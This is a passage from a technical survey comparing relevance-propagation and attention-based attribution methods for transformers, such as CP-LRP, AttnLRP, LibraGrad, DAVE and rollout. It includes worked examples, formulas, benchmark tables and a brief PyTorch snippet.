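| Dataset | Gradient × Input | Attention rule only | LayerNorm rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
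| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Meld-S (dialogue) | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Semaine (dialogue) | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

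Most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule, which alone raised the score on all nine datasets, by 0.049 on average. The attention rule alone raised it by 0.009 on average, but lowered it on IMDB and BACE. Adding the attention rule to the LayerNorm rule helped on every dataset, but by only 0.006 on average and 0.001 on SST-2. The results table has no error bars, so a difference of 0.001 means very little, but small gains on all nine datasets are unlikely to be pure noise.

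The attention rule did better on the pruning test, which removes the least relevant tokens first and measures the squared error. On IMDB the rule alone reduced the error from 0.87 to 0.77, although it had made the activation score worse on the same data. On SST-2 the LayerNorm rule reduced the error from 2.10 to 1.78, and adding the attention rule reduced it further to 1.56. But the attention rule alone increased the error on three of the nine datasets.

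These tests provide little evidence about the routing effect that the rule leaves out. In the text experiments, replacing a word with a placeholder isn't the same as masking it, because the placeholder still has a key and a value and still takes attention from the other tokens. The tests also compare the rule with the ordinary gradient, whose routing term breaks conservation through the covariance of logits and values. The ablation therefore suggests that dropping that term is often better than keeping it, though a better way of crediting the routing could still outperform both.

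### LibraGrad and the case for cutting a path

Later methods have made the same choice for attention, as has much of the work on circuit tracing, which maps a model's computation as a graph. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) call a function complete if the Gradient × Input scores of its inputs and bias terms add up to its output. Classical image networks built from linear layers and ReLU activations have this property. If a network multiplies any two complete functions together, the scores add up to twice the output.

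They offer two remedies. One is to scale the gradients of the two factors by numbers that add up to 1, such as ½ and ½. This works only if both factors are complete. The other is to treat one factor as a constant, in which case only the remaining factor has to be complete. LibraGrad uses halves for SwiGLU layers, in which two feed-forward branches multiply each other. For attention it computes

$$[\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)]_{\text{constant}}\,V,$$

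so that the gradient passes through the values only.

Mehri and colleagues can't split the credit for attention equally between the values and the attention weights, because the softmax isn't complete under Gradient × Input. When all the logits are zero, their Gradient × Input scores are also zero, but the softmax still gives every token a positive weight. In the running example, halving both paths would give the values 1.5 and the query and keys 0.824, for a total of 2.324 instead of 3. This conservation argument rules out one simple way of crediting the attention weights, but it doesn't show that they deserve no credit.

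With all its corrections, LibraGrad conserves the output across a whole network when bias contributions are included. Its average error on seven vision transformers was 0.0 to one decimal place, while the error of CP-LRP ranged from 7.8 to 1,233, depending on the model. Ali and colleagues had found only mild breaks in conservation in their own models, probably caused by biases in the linear layers. In the vision experiment, the largest error was on EVA2-S, which contains SwiGLU layers. CP-LRP has no rule for these layers, and their product doubles the relevance unless corrected. Conserving relevance in the attention heads therefore does not guarantee that the whole network conserves it.

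The corrections also improved the ranking of image patches. Mehri and colleagues occluded the patches each method ranked most important first, and scored the method higher the sooner the model's accuracy fell. The average score for Gradient × Input over the seven models rose from 30.7 to 45.1. There were exceptions, although Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. On a set of medical X-rays, the same correction lowered one model's Gradient × Input score from 25.5 to 21.6.

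The LibraGrad ablation on EVA2-S separates the effects of attention and normalization more clearly than these averages do. It uses FullGrad+, which sums Gradient × Input scores from every layer and from the biases. The table gives the occlusion score with the other LibraGrad corrections left on.

| | Ordinary LayerNorm gradient | Constant standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary attention gradient** | 61.2 | 65.2 |
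| **Constant attention weights** | 49.9 | 71.7 |

Freezing the attention weights raised the score by 6.5 when the LayerNorm correction was on, but lowered it by 11.3 when the correction was off. The activation test on IMDB and BACE showed the same pattern, where the attention rule hurt by itself but helped when combined with the LayerNorm correction.

The LayerNorm correction adds 21.8 points when the attention gradient is also corrected, but only 4.0 points when it isn't. Mehri and colleagues overstate the correction's importance when they conclude from the first figure that LayerNorm is the most significant factor, since much of that difference comes from the harm of correcting attention without correcting LayerNorm. On a different measure, how well the scores pick out the object in an image, removing either correction lowers the result by about the same amount, from 79.4 to 72.2 without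 the attention correction and to 72.1 without the LayerNorm correction.

### DAVE and the stability of the gradient

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, reach the value-only rule from a concern with stability. Small changes to an image can alter a vision transformer's gradient a great deal even when the prediction stays the same. They write each layer as a linear operator that itself depends on the input, $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $B$ is a constant bias. The derivative in a direction $dX$ then has two parts:

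$$dF = \underbrace{L(X)\,dX}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(dL(X)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}.$$

For an attention head, the operator multiplies the tokens by the attention weights and by the value and output matrices. The effective transformation is therefore the value path, and the operator variation is the routing path. DAVE discards the operator variation in every layer, using the same kind of detaching as CP-LRP. Wróbel and colleagues argue that this term can magnify tiny perturbations, and they want to explain the transformation behind a prediction rather than its sensitivity to infinitesimal changes.

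DAVE computes the effective transformation separately for 50 versions of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees with a little noise added. It then undoes the rotations, averages the results and multiplies the average by the original image. DAVE holds the attention weights fixed within each version, but they differ between versions, so the final map reflects how the network routes information across similar images rather than under a single attention pattern.

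This averaging still doesn't credit a token for its effect on the attention weights. In the running example, small changes to the keys would produce slightly different weights for token 2, but their average would still multiply a value of 0.

Wróbel and colleagues measured what share of the attribution fell inside the box annotators drew around the object. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the share was 55.3% for Gradient × Input and 78.6% for DAVE. This compares complete methods, so it doesn't separate the effect of detaching the attention weights from the effect of averaging over 50 images. A high share is also evidence for a method only if the model relies on the object and not on its background.

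### The objection that routing goes unexplained

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the 2022 rules considerably improved attribution for transformers. But they object that stopping the relevance at the softmax avoids the problem of explaining a nonlinear operation rather than solving it. The queries and keys get no relevance scores, so one can't trace a prediction to the units that compute them. Achtibat and colleagues say that AttnLRP, unlike CP-LRP, makes it possible to analyze the key and value layers inside attention. AttnLRP does have this advantage for the keys, but CP-LRP already assigns relevance to the values.

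In a hypothetical example, a language model reads "Mary is in Paris. John is in Rome. Where is John?", and a head at the last position copies the city from the matching sentence. Replacing the final "John" with "Mary" would make the head copy "Paris" instead. If the attention weights are held fixed, the attribution assigns the head's relevance to the position of "Rome" and gives the final "John" no credit for directing attention there. The final "John" may still get some credit if other heads carry its content forward along their value paths, but the attribution doesn't explain why the head attended to the second sentence.

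*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts several backward attribution methods as a game played through the network, also freezes the attention weights. It describes the result as an explanation of the network conditioned on the attention pattern that occurred. This suggests that the value-only rule correctly answers a narrower question. If the question is which city the head copied, "Rome" is the right answer.

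The paper also reports that freezing the attention weights improved localization on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.711 compared with 0.624 for the ordinary gradient through the attention block. This supports the value-only rule over the raw gradient, although the researchers had selected the configuration for its localization. The raw gradient is also a weak baseline, and AttnLRP doesn't use it for attention.

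The conditional reading defends the rule only if readers remember that the attention weights are held fixed. Readers can easily misread a score of 0 as meaning that a token had no effect and could be deleted safely, which would be badly wrong for the token whose leave-one-out score was −3. In real models, attention sinks are likely to be misread this way. The value-only rule gives a sink with a short value vector a score near zero in that head, but masking the sink would redistribute its attention to all the other tokens.

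## Passing relevance into the attention weights

A propagation rule can credit the routing path only if it carries relevance backward through three operations: the product of attention weights and values, the softmax, and the product of queries and keys. The basic LRP rule suits none of them. When researchers applied it to them, the total relevance doubled at each product, and some scores became extremely large. AttnLRP uses stable rules instead, but it assigns part of the relevance to a constant that belongs to no token. In the running example, 1.912 of the 3 units of relevance reach the tokens, and token 2 still doesn't receive the −1 that leave-one-out gives it.

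### The first rules for attention

According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ding and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to attention, in a 2017 study of machine translation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to find out which heads of a translation model matter most. It needed scores only for heads, so the backward pass stopped at the encoder layer under study, before reaching the input words. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, remark that neither paper describes any rules beyond the original LRP ones. Ding and colleagues skipped all nonlinear activation functions. Achtibat and colleagues assume that this included the softmax, in which case each logit would have inherited the relevance of its attention weight.

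The basic rule is defined for inputs and fixed weights, so applying it to the product $AV$ takes two passes, treating first $A$ and then $V$ as the fixed weights. Each pass distributes the full relevance, so the total doubles. In the example, the value of token 1 and its attention weight each receive 3. If the attention weight's 3 is passed on to the logit, the relevance doubles again at the product of query and key, which receive 3 each, and the total grows from 3 to 9.

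Voita and colleagues gave the softmax a rule of its own. They wanted to measure how much each word of a translation depends on the source sentence and how much on the words the model has already generated, so relevance had to reach every token on both sides. They approximate an attention weight by its value when all logits are zero, plus a derivative term for each logit. The constant part is shared equally among the $n$ logits, so the contribution of logit $i$ to weight $k$ is

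$$z_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\,A_k(0) + \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial Z_i}\,Z_i.$$

The relevance of the weight then goes to the logits in proportion to their positive contributions. Voita and colleagues ignored negative contributions because preliminary heatmaps that included them showed no reasonable patterns.

In the example, the constant part of token 1's weight is 0.5, or 0.25 per logit. The derivative term adds 0.206 for token 1's logit and nothing for token 2's, which is 0. The weight's relevance is therefore split between the two logits in the ratio 0.456 to 0.25, so token 2's logit receives 35%, even though raising that logit can only lower token 1's weight.

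Achtibat and colleagues object to the equal sharing for a different, numerical reason. The next step backward divides the relevance of a logit by the logit, which can produce very large values if a logit near zero has received relevance. Suppose a query and a key have two components that contribute 1 and −0.999, so the logit is 0.001. If the logit has relevance 1, the two components receive 1,000 and −999.

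Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the problem on LLaMA 2-7b with a question about how high the 1922 Everest expedition climbed. With AttnLRP's own softmax rule, the relevance values lay between −4 and 4. Replacing only that rule, either with equal sharing or with inheritance, produced positive and negative values with magnitudes around $10^{15}$, and heatmaps that looked like random noise. This is only one prompt, but the effect is hard to dismiss. However, it doesn't quite test Voita and colleagues' method, because their rule for the remaining layers divides only by positive contributions, which can't cancel each other. Achtibat and colleagues left the older variants out of their benchmark because these were unstable in preliminary experiments.

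The version by Voita and colleagues also doubles relevance, since it treats every operation in the attention layer except the softmax as linear, including the product of weights and values. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the earlier methods enforce conservation artificially, by normalizing the relevance afterwards. These include a 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues that combines relevance with gradients. Rescaling corrects the total relevance but not necessarily how it is divided among tokens. If relevance doubles inside the heads but not in the residual stream, a single rescaling at the end still leaves too much of it with tokens that act through attention.

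### Half to the weight, half to the value

AttnLRP handles the product of weights and values in two steps. Component $p$ of the head's output is a sum of products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, and the basic LRP rule divides the relevance among these products according to their size. Each product then gives half of its share to the attention weight and half to the value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}).$$

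Dividing by 2 removes the doubling. In the example, the product is 3 for token 1 and 0 for token 2, so the values and the attention weights each receive (1.5, 0).

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split in two ways. The first uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors one at a time and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders. Each factor has a baseline value of zero until it is added. With two factors, the product therefore stays at zero when the first is added and reaches its full value when the second is added. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. With $N$ factors, each gets $1/N$.

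The other justification is a Taylor expansion around the actual input. It assigns the whole product to each factor, as Gradient × Input does, so the two contributions sum to twice the output and the remainder equals minus the output. Splitting the remainder equally between the factors leaves each with half the product, and so does dropping the remainder and rescaling the contributions to sum to the output.

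The Shapley argument depends on its baseline, and a softmax can't produce a row of zeros. Uniform attention is at least as natural a baseline for the weights. With a baseline of 0.5 for the weight of token 1 and 0 for its value, adding the value first raises the product to 2, and then adding the weight raises it to 3. In the other order, the weight adds nothing and the value adds 3. The averages are 0.5 for the weight and 2.5 for the value, instead of the 1.5 each that zero baselines give. The equal split therefore depends on choosing zero to represent absence, as it did when Integrated Gradients divided $x_1x_2$.

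Researchers had already tried an equal split in LSTMs, as well as the rule that gives all the relevance to the content. Achtibat and colleagues also apply the equal split outside attention, to feed-forward layers in which one branch multiplies another and to the routers that weight the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

### The constant that absorbs relevance

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses the derivative at the actual logits. It writes each attention weight as a linear part and a constant,

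$$A_k = \sum_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial Z_i}\,Z_i + b_k,$$

and divides the relevance of $A_k$ among the terms in proportion to their size. The derivative is $A_k(\mathbf{1}_{k=i} - A_i)$, so the factor $A_k$ cancels, and adding up what logit $i$ receives from all the weights in its row gives

$$R(Z_i) = Z_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_k R(A_k)\Big).$$

The term in brackets is positive if the weight of token $i$ received more than its proportional share of the row's relevance. It is negative for a token with a large weight and a small value, which is how the rule accounts for competition between tokens.

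The constants $b_k$ absorb some of the relevance, so the logits' total relevance usually differs from that of the weights. Ali and colleagues had argued for strict conservation, without such a term. Achtibat and colleagues reply that a softmax over $N$ logits still gives every token a weight of $1/N$ when all the logits are zero. This output can't come from the logits, so it resembles the bias of a linear layer, and LRP has long allowed biases to absorb relevance. They count the relevance as preserved because a bias can be thought of as an extra unit. Mehri and colleagues start from the same property of the softmax but cut the path altogether.

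The constant also solves the numerical problem because every $R(Z_i)$ contains the logit $Z_i$ as a factor, which cancels when the next step divides by $Z_i$. A logit of zero receives no relevance.

However, the $1/N$ argument explains only part of the constant. In the example, the weight of token 1 is 0.75, which splits into a linear part of 0.206 and a constant of 0.544. Uniform attention accounts for 0.5 of the constant, and the other 0.044 is the error of the linear approximation. This error grows as the softmax saturates. With a key of 10, the weight of token 1 is 0.99995, the linear part is about 0.0005 and the constant is nearly 1. The logits raised the weight from 0.5 to nearly 1, but AttnLRP assigns them almost no relevance.

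Achtibat and colleagues argue that this effect is less severe in attention because half of the relevance has already gone to the values. For vision transformers, they also propose a softmax rule that counts only positive contributions. This rule takes more computation, so if speed matters they recommend bypassing the softmax, as CP-LRP does.

### What the tokens receive

In the example, the logit of token 1 receives $1.099 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1.5) = 0.412$, and the logit of token 2 receives nothing because it is zero. A second equal split then divides the relevance of each logit between its query and its key:

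$$R(Q_{jr}) = \sum_i \frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}}{2\sqrt d\,Z_{ji}}\,R(Z_{ji}), \qquad R(K_{ir}) = \sum_j \frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}}{2\sqrt d\,Z_{ji}}\,R(Z_{ji}),$$

where $r$ runs over the components of the query and key vectors. The table shows the result, along with the scores after adding $\ln 2$ to both keys, which leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged.

| | Original keys | Both keys raised by ln 2 |
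|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Value of token 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Key of token 1 | 0.206 | 0.336 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | −0.130 |
| Absorbed by the constant | 1.088 | 1.088 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

In the second column, the logits receive 0.672 and −0.260, which again sum to 0.412. The offset moves credit between the tokens, as it did for Gradient × Input. Token 2 scores 0 in one column and −0.130 in the other, and neither is close to its leave-one-out score of −1.

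The bracket in the softmax rule has the right sign for token 2, at −0.375 in both columns. The next step loses the information about competition because it multiplies the bracket by a logit whose zero point is arbitrary. If both keys were 10 higher, the logits would receive relevance of 4.16 and −3.75 from an output of only 3.

You et al. expect the softmax rule to fail in two situations. The first is when the logits are large but similar. They attribute this failure to the derivative providing too little signal, but the offset alone is enough to make the scores unreliable. The second is when all logits in a row are equal, where they say LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that have no effect. That description fits the equal sharing of Voita et al. better than AttnLRP, which assigns no relevance to a logit of zero.

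AttnLRP detects some effects that the value-only rule can't. If the tokens swap values, token 1 contributes nothing to the output but has a leave-one-out score of −3. The value-only rule gives it 0, while AttnLRP gives its key −0.206, which has the right sign but is far too small. If the keys are 0 and $-\ln 3$, which produce the same attention weights, AttnLRP assigns the −0.206 to token 2 instead, even though token 2 supplies the entire output.

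For a head with one output number, a short formula gives the total relevance that gets through. If the relevance arriving at the output equals $O$, the values receive $O/2$ and the queries and keys together receive half the covariance of the logits and values, so the total is

$$\tfrac12\big(O + \mathrm{Cov}(Z, V)\big).$$

In the example, the total is $(3 + 0.824)/2 = 1.912$. The covariance can be larger than the output, and then the head passes on more relevance than it received. If the value of token 2 were −8, the output would be 1 and the total 1.736. This would leave the constant with −0.736, so "absorbing" is a misleading word here.

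When the softmax saturates, the covariance vanishes and the head passes on half of its relevance, all of it through the values. Relevance that stays in the residual stream isn't halved. After four successive saturated heads, only a sixteenth remains, so the rule favors tokens whose information reaches the output through few attention layers. CP-LRP doesn't favor these tokens, although AttnLRP still outscored it in the perturbation tests of Achtibat and colleagues.

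### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

The three rules reduce to a small change in the forward pass. Arras and colleagues show that one can compute AttnLRP with ordinary Gradient × Input after replacing each product $z_az_b$ by

$$\tfrac12\,z_az_b + \big[\tfrac12\,z_az_b\big]_{\text{constant}}.$$

The sum is still $z_az_b$, so the network's output doesn't change, but only half of it has a derivative. Both factors therefore receive half the usual gradient, which is exactly the equal split. The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it already is Gradient × Input. In PyTorch, an attention head becomes:

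```
def half(x):
    return 0.5 * x + (0.5 * x).detach()

Z = half(Q @ K.T) / d**0.5
A = torch.softmax(Z, dim=-1)
O = half(A @ V)
```

AttnLRP halves relevance once on the way to a value and twice on the way to a query or key. Within a single head, it therefore gives the Gradient × Input scores multiplied by ½ for the value and by ¼ for the query and the key. The original scores of 3, 0.824 and 0.824 become 1.5, 0.206 and 0.206.

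This explains why the method has the same offset and saturation problems as the raw gradient. It shrinks the routing term without changing how that term divides among the tokens. The three multipliers also add up to 1, like the path weights of Jantsch and colleagues. Over a whole network, AttnLRP differs much more from Gradient × Input, because it also holds the standard deviation in layer normalization constant and passes relevance unchanged through the feed-forward activation functions.

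The gradient form involves no division, so it needs no stabilizing constant. It also ran faster when Arras and colleagues compared it with the library that Achtibat and colleagues released, which computes relevance explicitly at every layer. It was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the GPU. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same form to score the inputs of a forecasting transformer, averaging the absolute relevance of each input over many examples.

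### Scores for queries and keys

In the hypothetical prompt about Mary in Paris and John in Rome, AttnLRP can credit the final "John" through its query and the earlier "John" through a key. But if the head's attention is saturated, with a weight near 1 on one sentence, AttnLRP sends almost nothing to the query and keys that produced that weight.

Little published evidence yet shows that these scores are useful. Achtibat and colleagues leave the study of query and key layers to future work, and their main demonstration concerns neurons in the feed-forward layers. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completes the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, the researchers identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold places. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.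 This shows that relevance scores can locate neurons worth editing, but CP-LRP also passes relevance to feed-forward neurons, so the demonstration doesn't depend on the rules for attention weights.

LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, part of the documentation for Achtibat and colleagues' library, traces relevance through TinyLlama's residual stream for the prompt "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", which the model completes with "dogs". In the early layers, relevance appears on "cats", "dogs" and the start-of-sequence token, while the final "my" has the highest score. The documentation attributes this to the token's role as a query. That may be part of the reason, but the model also reads its prediction from the final position, where the heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so the value-only rule would send relevance there too. Separating the two explanations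 would require the relevance scores of the queries themselves.

Query and key relevance also combines a token's content with its position in the sequence. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) treats a separate attribution to position as what LRP has been missing.

### Does the grouping of a product matter?

You et al. object to the equal split itself. For a product of three factors, the scores depend on where the brackets go. Take $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$. If the network first computes $2 \cdot 3$ and then multiplies by 4, the last factor receives 12 and the first two share the other 12, for scores of (6, 6, 12). If it computes $3 \cdot 4$ first, the scores are (12, 6, 6). In both cases, setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24, so leave-one-out gives all three factors the same score.

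You et al. show that AttnLRP's bilinear rule violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Earlier work had shown that LRP violates it for some other layers.

Attention without the softmax is a triple product of this kind. A model can compute it as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$, with the same result. Under the equal split, the values receive half of the relevance in the first version and a quarter in the second, while the queries receive a quarter in the first and half in the second. Queries belong to the positions that collect information and values to the positions that supply it, so the order of multiplication changes how relevance is divided between these two sets of tokens.

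You and colleagues measured this effect using two such networks with identical weights but different brackets. Both classify handwritten digits from MNIST, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 1 for Integrated Gradients, as it must be for any invariant method.

Neither method agreed with leave-one-out, which here meant setting one pixel at a time to zero. The correlation for AttnLRP was 0.07 with one bracketing and −0.07 with the other, and for Integrated Gradients it was −0.37 with both. AttnLRP's attributions do depend on the bracketing, but this can't be the main reason for their poor agreement in this test, because Integrated Gradients doesn't have that dependence and did worse.

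The 0.79 figure also doesn't transfer to ordinary transformers, where the softmax comes between the two products, so the network has to compute $QK^\top$ first and can't regroup the factors. You et al. acknowledge that this rules out a direct test, and claim only that standard attention may have the same weakness for certain operations.

Some regroupings remain possible with a softmax, but the most common ones are harmless. For example, one can multiply the values by the output matrix before or after averaging them with the attention weights. AttnLRP gives the same token scores either way, except for differences caused by its stabilizing constant, because halving a gradient has the same effect before or after a fixed linear layer.

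Regrouping the operations of the softmax itself, however, can change the attribution. The softmax ends by dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and one can postpone this division until after the multiplication by the values. In the example, the head would compute $3 \times 4 + 1 \times 0 = 12$ and then multiply by ¼. Applying the equal split to every product would give 1.5 to the factor of ¼ and 0.75 to the value of token 1, half of what that value receives under AttnLRP. AttnLRP avoids this by treating the softmax as one indivisible operation, which is sensible but still a choice about the implementation.

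You and colleagues suggest extending the same idea to larger parts of the attention layer by treating a whole block as one unit during the backward pass. They compare this to merging a batch normalization layer with the layer before it, which removes a similar dependence in image networks. For the plain product $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4$, a single three-way split would give 8 to each factor regardless of the brackets. They call the approach promising for attention, but they don't specify a rule for dividing relevance inside the block, and they list the lack of a remedy among their paper's limitations.

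Shapley values over the source tokens would be one such rule. Suppose the head in the example outputs 0 when it has no source to attend to. Adding token 1 first raises the output to 4, and adding token 2 then lowers it to 3. In the other order, token 2 adds nothing and token 1 then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 3.5 for token 1 and −0.5 for token 2. These scores add up to the output, they don't depend on the offset of the keys, and token 2's score is negative because it reduces the attention on token 1. But an exact calculation has to consider every subset of the source tokens, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional token. The query also receives no score, because the output is divided only among the source tokens.

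## Scores built on the attention matrix itself

An attention matrix contains a nonnegative number for every pair of positions, and each row adds up to 1. It looks like an attribution, so many researchers read it as one instead of passing relevance through the layer. In the running example, raw attention gives token 1 a score of 0.75 and token 2 a score of 0.25. These scores stay the same if the tokens swap values, even though the output falls from 3 to 1. Later methods keep the matrix but add information about the values, first through the lengths of the value vectors and then through gradients.

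### Rollout

A transformer has one attention matrix per head and layer. From the second layer on, a position no longer stands for a single token, because its vector already contains information from other positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the weights over the heads of each layer and approximate the layer by

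$$X_{l+1} = X_l + A^{(l)}X_l = (I + A^{(l)})\,X_l,$$

where the rows of $X_l$ are the vectors at all positions. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each vector past the attention layer unchanged. Rescaling the rows to add up to 1 and multiplying the layers together gives

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}.$$

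Each entry of the matrix product is a sum over all paths from an input token to a final position, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Suppose the head in the example sits above another layer. In the lower layer, position 2 gives 0.8 of its attention to token 1 and 0.2 to itself, and the other positions attend only to themselves. In the upper layer, the query position now gives 0.375 to position 1, 0.125 to position 2 and 0.5 to itself. Position 2 takes 0.4 of its content from token 1 and 0.6 from token 2, so token 1 scores $0.375 + 0.125 \times 0.4 = 0.425$ and token 2 scores $0.125 \times 0.6 = 0.075$.

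Rollout would be exact, up to a constant factor, for a network with one head per layer, value and output matrices that change nothing, and no feed-forward or normalization layers. Even then, like the value-only rule, it would describe only how content moves when the attention weights are held fixed.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow between a position and an input token. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the path from token 1 through position 2 has a capacity of 0.125, whereas its value in rollout is 0.05. Flow takes much more computation than rollout, since its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

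They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. As a reference, they replaced each word with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between raw attention and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last. In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. The improvement nearly disappeared on a language model fine-tuned for film reviews, where they used the input gradient as the reference. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

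### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions. The two best-known papers focus on LSTM classifiers with a single attention layer on top. That layer uses its attention weights to average the LSTM's hidden states, one per word, so the hidden states serve as the values.

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions. They found that neither was consistently true.

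Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With an LSTM encoder, the average τ between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With an encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. Part of this difference arises because they detached the attention weights before computing gradients, so in the simpler encoder each word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor. But leave-one-out scores, which involve no detaching, also agreed much better with attention in the simpler encoder.

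To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each input 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that emphasized "was" instead gave practically the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many inputs in every dataset. But changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital notes that the model had classified as belonging to diabetic patients. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few decisive words are responsible.

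These results probably occur because moving attention between tokens changes the output only if their values differ, as the factor $V_i - O$ in the routing gradient shows. Each of an LSTM's hidden states can contain evidence from the whole text, so many of them may be nearly interchangeable.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but object to the argument from alternative weights. A model's attention weights are computed by a component trained together with the rest of the model, while Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each input, without a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't invalidate the first.

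They first checked whether the models needed attention by making all attention weights equal. On AG News, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling weights that a model doesn't need reveals little about attention, so they dropped this dataset and the newsgroup posts. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about word importance that another model can use.

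Finally, they trained a whole model to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. The model succeeded, but its attention weights were less extreme than those found input by input. The simple network also did worse with these weights than with the original ones, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes task and 0.700 on IMDB, where the original weights gave 0.905. But on the anemia task, it did equally well with both sets. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that requiring the second model to repeat the first one's mistakes pushes it towards the same patterns in the data, and so towards similar attention.

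Wiegreffe and Pinter show that trained attention isn't arbitrary. But the weak correlations, which neither side disputes, matter more for attributing a single prediction.

### Including the length of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, score a source token by the length of the vector that it adds to the query position,

$$\lVert A_{ji}\,V_iW_O\rVert,$$

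where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. In the running example, whose output matrix is simply 1, this gives scores of 3 and 0. Raw attention gives token 2 a quarter of the credit, while the norm-based score gives it none. An attention sink with a short value vector gets a low score for the same reason.

When the output is a single number, the norm-based score is the absolute value of the value-only score, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the output. If the values were 4 and −4, the output would be 2 and the norm-based scores would be 3 and 1, even though token 2 lowers the output by 1.

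ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends this approach to the whole attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalization. It writes the block's output as a sum of one vector per source token and scores each token by how close its vector is to that sum. A token scores 0 if its vector is further from the sum than the zero vector is. With the values 4 and −4, ALTI gives all the credit to token 1. It then multiplies the layers together as rollout does, but it measures the residual connection's share instead of fixing it at one half.

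### Weighting attention by its gradient

None of these scores depends on which output one wants to explain. For an image of a cat and a dog, rollout gives the same map for both classes. Multiplying the attention weights by the gradient of one class's output with respect to those weights makes the map specific to that class.

This gradient contains the values. Since $O_j = \sum_i A_{ji}V_i$, the chain rule gives

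$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ji}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial O_j}\cdot V_i.$$

The first factor is the downstream gradient, which states how the final output responds to the head's output at position $j$. Its dot product with $V_i$ measures how far the content of token $i$ would push the final output. Multiplying by the attention weight gives

$$A_{ji}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ji}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial O_j}\cdot A_{ji}V_i,$$

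which is exactly the Gradient × Input score that $V_i$ receives from query position $j$. For a single head whose output is the one to explain, attention times gradient is therefore the value-only rule in another form. It gives scores of 3 and 0 in the example, even though the method never sends relevance through the values.

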